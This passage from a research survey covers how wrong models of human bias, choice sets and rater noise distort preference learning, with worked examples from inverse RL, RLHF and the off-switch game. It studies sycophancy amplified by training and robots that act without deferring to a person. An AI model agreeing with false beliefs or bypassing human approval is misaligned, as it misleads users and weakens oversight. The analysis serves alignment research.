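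Villin and colleagues extend their limit on the loss, which holds for demonstrators who nearly fit the assistant's model, to unfamiliar environments. The extended limit covers losses from limited data, from the demonstrator's own mistakes, and from preferences that none of the earlier environments could reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce this last part. They tested learned rewards in 1,000 unfamiliar environments after 100 demonstrations. The largest loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, and 0.03 when the learner could choose among ten very different ones. The simulated demonstrators behaved exactly as the assistant assumed.

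In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) also prove bounds on regret when the dynamics or the discount rate change. Their method learns the reward and plans for the new environment together, which stops some estimation errors from directly affecting the plan. They tested it on simulated sepsis treatment. Their theory also assumes that the human model is correct.

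## Assuming the wrong bias or the wrong set of options

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an assistant assuming the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that attributes the delay to steep discounting of the future might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

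The bound in the previous section keeps the error in the inferred preferences small only while the human model predicts the person's behaviour well. When the model is wrong about the kind of mistake a person makes, the assistant can end up believing the opposite of the truth. A case with two options shows when this happens. Suppose one option is worth δ more to the person than the other, and the assistant is trying to work out which one it is. Under a Boltzmann model, as with Nora's questionnaires, each choice moves the log odds towards the option picked, here by βδ. If the person picks the worse option a fraction q of the time, then after n choices the log odds of the truth have changed by

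nβδ(1 − 2q).

The assumed β changes the size of this number but not its sign, which depends only on whether q is above one half. Random mistakes can't push q above one half, because even someone who chooses by tossing a coin picks the worse option only half the time. But a systematic bias can, and an assistant using the Boltzmann model will then infer that the person prefers the worse option and grow more confident of this as it observes more choices.

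### The walker who never sees the larger reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with many different biases. They started from the standard calculation of a state's value, called the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

A program repeats this update until the values settle, and a rational person takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the update at a time.

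| Part of the update | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Better actions become more likely, not certain | Random mistakes (Boltzmann rationality) |
| Outcome probabilities | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Outcome probabilities | Good or bad outcomes seem likelier | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Large rewards shrink, and losses count differently from gains | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale |
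| Adding up rewards | The most intense moment counts most | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | The future counts for less, or for nothing after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

One simulated person walks across a small grid of slippery ice that has two rewards. The walker looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the nearer reward, and heads for it. An assistant with a Boltzmann model concludes that the nearer reward is not much smaller than the other one, because a Boltzmann-rational person would take that route only if that were true.

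Suppose there is no slipping, the near reward is three steps away, and the far reward is six steps away. The far reward is worth 4 and the near one 1. The assistant knows the two values but considers each reward equally likely to be the larger one. It assumes β = 2 and γ = 0.9.

1. After discounting, the far reward is worth 0.9⁶ × 4 = 2.13 and the near one 0.9³ × 1 = 0.73. Under the assistant's model, the walker would head for the near reward only 6% of the time.

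2. If the near reward were the large one, the values would be 2.92 for the near reward and 0.53 for the far one, and the walker would head for the near reward 99% of the time.

3. After one walk, the assistant is therefore about 95% sure that the near reward is the large one. Asked to fetch one of the two, it fetches the one worth 1.

An assistant that knew how far the walker could see would learn nothing from the walk, because this walker heads for the near reward in both cases. It would have to pick at random, which is worth 2.5 on average. The assistant with the wrong model gets less than that on average, so it would have done better without watching the walk.

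Chan and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They built 20 random environments with ten states each, and an assistant watched up to 30 actions to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. They scored the assistant by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. In the walker example, ignoring the walk scores 0.69 and the wrong conclusion scores 2.9. Treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than ignoring the behaviour. When the assistant modelled each bias correctly, its scores differed between biases by far less than this error worsened them. A driving simulation gave the same result.

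An imperfect human model can still avoid the worst of this. In many cases, an assistant that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an assistant that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and a low discount rate. If the walker's assistant had assumed γ = 0.5, it would have been 58% sure that the near reward was the large one. That is still wrong, but a little other evidence would correct it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* likewise finds that adjusting the assumed rationality of answers that seem biased helps even when bias is detected imperfectly.

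### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

A bias that misleads an assistant with the wrong model can be useful to one with the right model. Suppose the large reward on the ice is worth 4 and the assistant wants to know whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A perfectly rational person walks to the large reward in both cases, so the assistant learns nothing about the small one. Chan and colleagues show that someone who looks five steps ahead heads for the small reward if it is worth 1 and for the large one if the small one is worth nothing.

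In the random environments, every bias except the distortion of gains and losses could, at some strength and with enough data, make the person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. Moderately strong optimism made it the most informative.

In the driving simulation, a driver merges into a lane between two cars, and the assistant must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Those who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the front car if they cared enough about speed. An assistant that guesses evenly among the four weights scores 1.39, where lower is better. Watching the seven-step drivers improved the score only to 1.38, while watching the three-step drivers improved it to 0.69.

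Driving improved less than inference did. With a second inference method, Chan and colleagues measured how closely the direction of the inferred weights matched that of the true weights (1 is an exact match) and how well a car drove when it followed the inferred weights (1 is the best possible and 0 is going straight at constant speed).

| Driver plans ahead | Match with true weights | Quality of driving |
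|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.86 |

The least accurate weights still produced fairly good driving, and the most accurate ones did not produce the best.

These gains also depend on knowing the bias precisely. Chan and colleagues told the assistant exactly how far ahead each driver planned, and they simulated all the people in their experiments. They suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when teaching a robot, but did not test this.

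### Options the person did not have or did not notice

A shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and holds fewer peanuts, and buys it. An assistant that thinks the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call this error choice set misspecification, where the choice set is the list of options the person was choosing from. The assistant needs to know the choice set because the Boltzmann formula compares the chosen option with every alternative.

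If the person picks an option that isn't on the assistant's list, the assistant can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Otherwise the error may go undetected. Freedman and colleagues sort these undetected errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best of all the options, the person's and the assistant's combined, was open to the person, and B if it was only on the assistant's list. The number is 1 if the assistant's list only leaves out real options, 2 if it only includes false ones, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because a list that only leaves out real options contains nothing the person couldn't choose.

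Suppose Nora dislikes spicy food, and each extra point on a heat scale from 0 to 4 lowers her utility by 1. Her assistant initially assigns equal probability to her disliking heat and to her liking it by the same amount, and it assumes β = 1. At a restaurant, she orders a dish with a heat of 2. The table shows the probability the assistant then assigns to her disliking heat. The last column gives the average regret that Freedman and colleagues measured for each class in their own experiments.

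| Class | Heat of dishes on offer | Heat of dishes the assistant thinks were on offer | Belief with the true list | Belief with the assumed list | Average regret in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 88% | 73% | 0.04 |
| A2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 73% | 88% | −0.04 |
| A3 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 73% | 88% | −0.001 |
| B2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| B3 | 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 73% | 12% | 2.06 |

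In the A2 row, the assistant wrongly assumes Nora turned down a dish with a heat of 4. This makes it too sure that she dislikes heat, but it still orders her mild food.

In the B3 row, Nora chose the milder of two hot dishes, but the assistant thinks she chose the hottest of three. Given the assistant's list, someone who dislikes heat would order that dish 9% of the time, and someone who likes heat 67% of the time. The probability it assigns to her disliking heat therefore falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.67), or 12%. If the next restaurant offers dishes with a heat of 0 and 4, the assistant will order the 4. A different β wouldn't help, because any value above zero leaves that probability below 50%.

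Freedman and colleagues prove that some of these errors do no harm on average. Regret here is how much worse the assistant does than one that knows the true list of options, so it is negative when the wrong list happens to help. If the person would pick the same option from either list, swapping the true list and the assumed list changes the sign of the regret but not its size, as in rows A1 and A2. The average regret is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

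Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing an assistant a route across a grid with patches of lava. They ran 24 trials for each class, with randomly drawn lists of routes. The median regret was zero in all five classes, so a wrong list often didn't change what the assistant did. The worst B3 trial, however, had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst B2 trial. In one B3 example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the assistant's list was shorter and had less lava, so the assistant concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

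Freedman and colleagues think it is safer to overestimate how many options the person had than to underestimate it. A longer list is more likely to include the bad options the person turned down, which show what the person was trying to avoid.

But a long list of options doesn't prevent mistakes when the person overlooked a good one. The peanut assistant's list is too long, and the assistant still infers the opposite of the shopper's tastes. In another experiment, the simulated people considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal. The assistant assumed they had also considered and rejected a route that stayed out of the lava and never reached the goal. This one false option led to a regret of 0.67. A developer who lengthens the list can add poor options freely, but should check that the person knew about the attractive ones.

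More recent work models what people overlook. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tend to ignore ice when they plan a route. Driving on ice carries no penalty in itself, but the car slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit something. A standard reward inference method fit the drivers' behaviour poorly, even though it could adjust their rationality level, discount rate and rate of random moves, and could add a reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. The simulated drivers crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

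When a model fits behaviour poorly, the developer can at least see that something is wrong. A preference for the near reward fits the walker's behaviour almost perfectly, so the developer can't detect the assistant's error from the fit.

When Banerjee and colleagues modelled attention directly, they could recover the strength of several attentional biases from about 12 minutes of simulated driving in real traffic scenes. They assumed they knew what the drivers wanted, so they have not shown that an assistant could learn preferences and biases together. In their simpler grid tests, they also found it hard to measure a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the consequences of hitting one are so severe that even drivers with this tendency usually paid attention to them.

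Language models can also infer a preference from choices that the available options already explain. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about a country with two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, where people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would choose this way, so the choices aren't evidence that people like Tenits better. When the models themselves chose between a lottery and a fixed sum, both still leaned towards the currency people had chosen. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

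### Learning the bias from data

An assistant could try to avoid assuming the wrong bias by learning the bias from the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried this with neural networks that learned to plan as the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that behaviour alone can't separate biases from preferences, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the assistant knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

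One experiment simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Six kinds chose without noise. One of these was perfectly rational, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two discounted future rewards hyperbolically in different ways. The other six were noisy versions of these. For each kind, the assistant inferred the rewards and used them to plan. Its score was the reward it earned as a percentage of the best possible reward.

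| How the assistant models the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the bias and the rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86% |
| Learns both together, starting from nothing | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption, but the networks used to learn it planned imprecisely. With perfectly rational people, an exact planner scored 98%, while these networks scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks available in 2019.

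The last row shows the results without the assumption that people are close to optimal. The assistant scored only 2.6% with each of the 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the rewards it learned had nothing to do with what they wanted. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner.

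The results for the exact planner also show that a systematic bias can be harmless. The planner assumed that people were almost perfectly rational, yet it scored between 96% and 99% with people who were overconfident, underconfident or discounted hyperbolically, as long as their choices had no added noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because, if a person eventually reaches the best square, the assistant learns where it is and can go straight there, however odd the person's route was. The score fell to 87.5% with short-sighted people, who may never reach the best square. It was 9% with people whose only departure from rationality was Boltzmann noise, because the planner treated their random mistakes as preferences.

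Language models offer another way to learn how people decide, since their training data contains a vast record of human behaviour. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared predictions from several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. Liu and colleagues found that these predictions matched how people expect others to behave, so a human model learned from text may include people's mistaken ideas about each other.

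### People who are still learning what they like

A person's mistakes can also change over time. Someone who is new to films may watch a lot of comedies before discovering they prefer thrillers, and an assistant that treats every choice as equally informed will overestimate how much they like comedies. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an assistant can infer from such a person. They prove results under two assumptions about how the person learns, and report no experiments.

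Under the weaker assumption, the person's total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, so their average regret shrinks to zero. The assistant can treat the person's latest choice as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's. With several states, it can do the same in each, and its total regret exceeds the person's by at most 1 per state.

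The assistant can't learn much else about this person. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or like all films equally, and their behaviour satisfies the assumption either way. If the thrillers run out, the assistant has no basis for suggesting another film.

The stronger assumption is that the person always chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimates, and that these estimates approach the truth. Such a person keeps trying every kind of film now and then, so the assistant can work out how much they like each kind from how often they choose it. For example, suppose β is 1 and thrillers are worth 2.83 more than comedies to a person. If they knew this, they would pick thrillers 94% of the time. Suppose they don't know it at first and start with eight comedies and two thrillers, but from then on pick thrillers with 94% probability.

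| Films watched | Comedies | Thrillers | Inferred advantage of thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | −1.39 |
| 100 | 13 | 87 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 937 | 2.70 |

The assistant gets the order wrong at first, then right, and its estimate slowly approaches the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, if the total error in the person's own estimates grows with the square root of the number of choices, the total error in the assistant's estimates grows only slightly faster, so its average error also shrinks to zero. The guarantee requires the assistant to know β, starts only after the person has tried every option, and is weak if they rarely choose some of them.

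Both assumptions rule out people who never learn. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with a strong confirmation bias can get stuck on a worse option forever. In one simulation, such a person's regret after 1,000 choices was 17 times that of an unbiased learner. An assistant that assumed their latest choice was the best would keep recommending the option they were stuck on. In another simulation, an assistant had to make an option fail 16 times in a row to tell the two kinds of people apart reliably. Biechy and colleagues consider this far too disruptive to try on real users.

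## Annotator errors in the training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a chatbot's reward model to the choices of raters, people who see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developers' human model is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1:

P(rater picks y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

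Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. Developers choose the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters pick one answer 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the other's. If they split evenly, both answers get the same reward, even if one was better and the raters missed the difference.

Training then maximizes the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence of the chatbot's new policy from its starting policy. This penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of answers that raters judged, where the reward model is most reliable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the exact solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

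π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ).

The starting policy gives answer y a probability of π₀(y). Training multiplies this probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### Which rater errors are harmless

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when raters are equally careful on every comparison, a wrong β rescales the rewards without changing the ranking of answers, as in other Boltzmann models.

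However, the noise doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the ranking is still right if raters misjudge each answer's value by a random amount, as long as the errors are independent and come from the same distribution for every answer. The proof also assumes unlimited data and raters who are equally likely to see any pair of answers.

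A perfect fit doesn't guarantee correct rewards. If raters always add a bonus for a confident tone, the Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices exactly, and the bonus becomes part of the reward. (Raters can also be mistaken about what the AI did, which a later section covers.)

### What the fitted reward ranks

When errors differ between answers, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who are equally likely to see every pair. The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model fits data:

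1. At the best fit, no small change in any reward makes the raters' choices more probable. For this formula, that means each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.
2. An answer's predicted number of wins rises with its reward.
3. If raters compare every pair equally often, an answer with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

The answer that raters choose most often is not always the best one. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C but find the other two comparisons hard. Suppose they pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

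The result also depends on how often the raters saw each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit minimizes the KL divergence between the raters' choices and the model's predictions, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. In Xing's example, doubling the number of comparisons between A and B puts A first, even though the raters choose as before.

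| Comparisons of A with B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as for each other pair | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Twice as many | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Disagreement between raters can have the same effect as uneven attention. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and whose users are mostly well-off. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value by having to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, because a choice shows which answer a user prefers but not how much is at stake for them.

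Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model has no information about which standard a rater used. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 4% of the prompts. The figure was 52% with only the helpfulness data and 25% with both. They reduced the 25% to 13% by estimating a range of possible values for each answer and scoring the answer near the bottom of that range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

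Xing looked for signs of a wrong rater model in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The test used 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots and measured the share of variation in the log odds that no set of scores could explain. This share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was correct. If that model were correct, a share this high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the misfit is small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, because the data pool votes from many people on many prompts. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose ranking chatbots by quantities such as the average win rate, which have a clear meaning even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

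Response times might help developers distinguish close comparisons from difficult ones. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. But judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot answers, so the pattern may not hold for raters.

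### Why the size of the rewards matters

Because of the KL penalty, the chatbot's policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, one is worth 1 more than the other, and λ is 0.5. Training should raise the probability of the better answer to 1 / (1 + exp(−1 / 0.5)) = 0.88. If the raters' true β is 2, the gap inferred with the Bradley-Terry model is twice the true gap, and the probability rises to 0.98.

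Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A developer who adjusts λ after checking the trained chatbot can therefore correct this error without knowing about it. But no single λ works if raters are more careful on some topics than on others. If β is 2 for coding questions and 0.5 for medical ones, then for the same true gap of 1, raters choose the better coding answer with probability 0.98 and the better medical answer with probability 0.73.

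### How training amplifies sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes sycophancy more likely on a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(r / λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. They take both averages over the answers the chatbot would have given before training. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

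For example, suppose half of a chatbot's answers to a prompt agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correcting answer has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3.

| λ | Average of exp(r / λ), correcting answers | Average of exp(r / λ), agreeing answers | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 45% |
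| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 41.2 | 85% |

Training reduces sycophancy when λ is 2 and increases it when λ is 1. Halving λ is equivalent to doubling every reward, so misjudging the raters' β by a factor of two can also determine whether training reduces or increases sycophancy, even though it doesn't change the ranking of answers.

When λ is large, only the average rewards matter. Shapira and colleagues trace these averages back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds of a rater picking an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive.

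When the rater model is wrong, training can make a chatbot less sycophantic even if raters favour agreement on average. In one counterexample, answers a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. Raters pick b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can reproduce. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher on average for correction, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

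The fit matches win rates, and raters pick the agreeing answer in only 48% of these comparisons. Raising a win rate by only eight percentage points, from 90% to 98%, adds a lot to the log odds.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the average log odds still give the right answer if they are large compared with the model's prediction errors. Suppose all actual and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average. Average log odds above 0.22 then guarantee that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

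The experiments used factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

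The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the scores may partly reflect differences in tone.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the reward of agreeing answers to keep them from becoming more common. In the example above, with λ at 0.5, the subtraction would be 0.86. They did not test the correction, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs.

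### Varying β by answer

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each choice its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The main experiment uses k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. If β is 1 for all four, the fitted reward is 1.1 higher for the biased answer. If D is instead 0.5 for the biased answer and 0.3 for the correct one, the fitted reward is 2.6 higher for the correct answer.

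Using the same β for all four choices would change the size of the inferred gap but not its direction. The method can reverse the direction because its β depends on which answer the rater picked, so the judge's opinion can outweigh the majority of raters. When the researchers based β only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, accuracy was 9%, about the same as with a fixed β. Accuracy was 55% when β depended only on the chosen answer.

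The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated the raters' choices. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. Before training, it had picked the correct answer 42% of the time.

| Correct choices to biased choices in the training data | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β varied by answer |
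|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 1 to 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 1 to 5 | 2% | 54% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better than β = 1 when biased choices outnumbered correct ones by three to one. The method did not noticeably reduce accuracy on a separate test of factual questions.

The gains depended on how well the judge detected each bias. The method raised the trained model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores in those cases.

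The experiments compared the method only with fixed and random values of β, so it is unclear whether discarding the choices the judge considered biased would have worked just as well. They also did not include real raters, whose biases may be harder to detect. Distributionally robust training, covered in a later section, prepares for a range of possible rater errors without trying to identify each one.

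### What language models assume about people

A language model that judges raters, or replaces them, has its own implicit model of human behavior. Liu and colleagues found that language models predict people will act more rationally than they do. The models' predictions resemble expected value theory, in which people always pick the option with the highest average payoff. On another dataset, the models' inferences from people's choices correlated strongly with the inferences other people made, but both may be wrong in the same way. A model that overestimates a rater's rationality could treat the rater's errors as preferences, as an assistant does when it overestimates β.

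*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a similar pattern when language models took the place of human participants in business experiments. In one, they forecast the next day's demand from past sales. Like people, the models overreacted to news when demand was stable and underreacted when it was unstable, but to a different degree. On average, their decisions were closer to optimal than people's.

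A model's own choices don't reliably show how it expects people to choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families questions designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but they often answered questions about beliefs rationally.

Describing a bias to a language model can also make the model show it. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. One abstract reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, another 1.31 times, and the third 1.07 times. The models then decided whether to accept each of a series of gambles. They showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported more of it, even though the research described it as a bias.

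## Assistants that defer to and work alongside people

An assistant that isn't sure what someone wants can often ask. It can propose an action and let the person approve or block it, but this helps only if the person usually judges correctly. A wrong model of the person can make the assistant ask too often or too rarely. A similar problem arises when the two share a task, because the assistant has to guess whether the person is just doing the work or also trying to show it something.

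### Acting, stopping or letting the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a person. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows what the action is worth, and the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person.

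Suppose the action is worth 2 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e.

1. Acting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so it beats switching off.
2. If the robot defers, the person allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 1 × e = 1.4 − 1.7e.
3. Deferring beats acting if 1.4 − 1.7e is more than 1.1, which means that e must be below about 0.18.

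If the person errs 10% of the time, a robot that estimates the person's error rate e at 1% or 17% still correctly defers. A robot that estimates e at 20% acts without asking and loses 0.13.

| Person's true error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice | Loss from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 1.10 | Defer | 0.30 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.10 | Defer | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 1.10 | Act | 0.21 |
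| 50% | 0.55 | 1.10 | Act | 0.55 |

A robot that overestimates the error rate e can lose at most 0.30, by failing to consult someone who never errs. It can lose more by underestimating e, because the true error rate can be much further above the boundary than below it. If it consults someone who decides by tossing a coin, it loses 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether its planned action would be good or bad. If the person sometimes errs, deferring is worthwhile only if the robot is uncertain enough about the action. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

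The robot can also be wrong about the action, which can do much more harm than a wrong e. Suppose the bad outcome is actually worth −10, but the robot thinks it is worth −1. It correctly believes that the person errs 25% of the time, so it acts, expecting a value of 1.1. The true expected value of acting is −1.6, while deferring would have been worth 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but they also found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the person.

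### Which mistakes the person makes

The person modeled so far is equally likely to err about good and bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational person, who errs less when more is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), where β is 1 divided by the β in their paper, which measures irrationality.

With β at 1, the person wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 27% of the time. Deferring is then worth 1.15, slightly more than acting. Acting becomes the better choice when β falls below about 0.86. If the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it acts without asking and loses 0.24. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when learning preferences, but here a robot that assumes a low β stops consulting the person.

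When the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the better of the other two options by

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on the value, and the second is what it would lose if the decision were random. When μ and β are both 1, the robot should defer only if σ is above about 1.4.

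Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot doesn't need a normal distribution or the Boltzmann formula. Five numbers settle its choice: the probability p that the action is good, its average value g if it is good, its average loss l if it is bad, and the person's error rate in each case. Deferring beats acting when

p × g × e₊ < (1 − p) × l × (1 − e₋).

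Here e₊ is the chance that the person blocks a good action, and e₋ is the chance that they allow a bad one. The left side is the value lost when the person blocks good actions, and the right side is the harm avoided when they stop bad ones. (The theorem as printed has the chance of a correct decision in one place where it needs the chance of an error, but the proof has the right version.)

In the example, this becomes 1.4e₊ < 0.3(1 − e₋), so blocking good actions matters nearly five times as much as allowing bad ones. Consider two people who are each wrong 21% of the time. A cautious one blocks every bad action and 30% of the good ones, and deferring to them is worth 0.98. A trusting one allows every good action and 70% of the bad ones, and deferring to them is worth 1.19. The robot should act without asking the cautious person but should ask the trusting one, and it could not work this out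 from their overall error rates alone.

### Choices that are hard to judge

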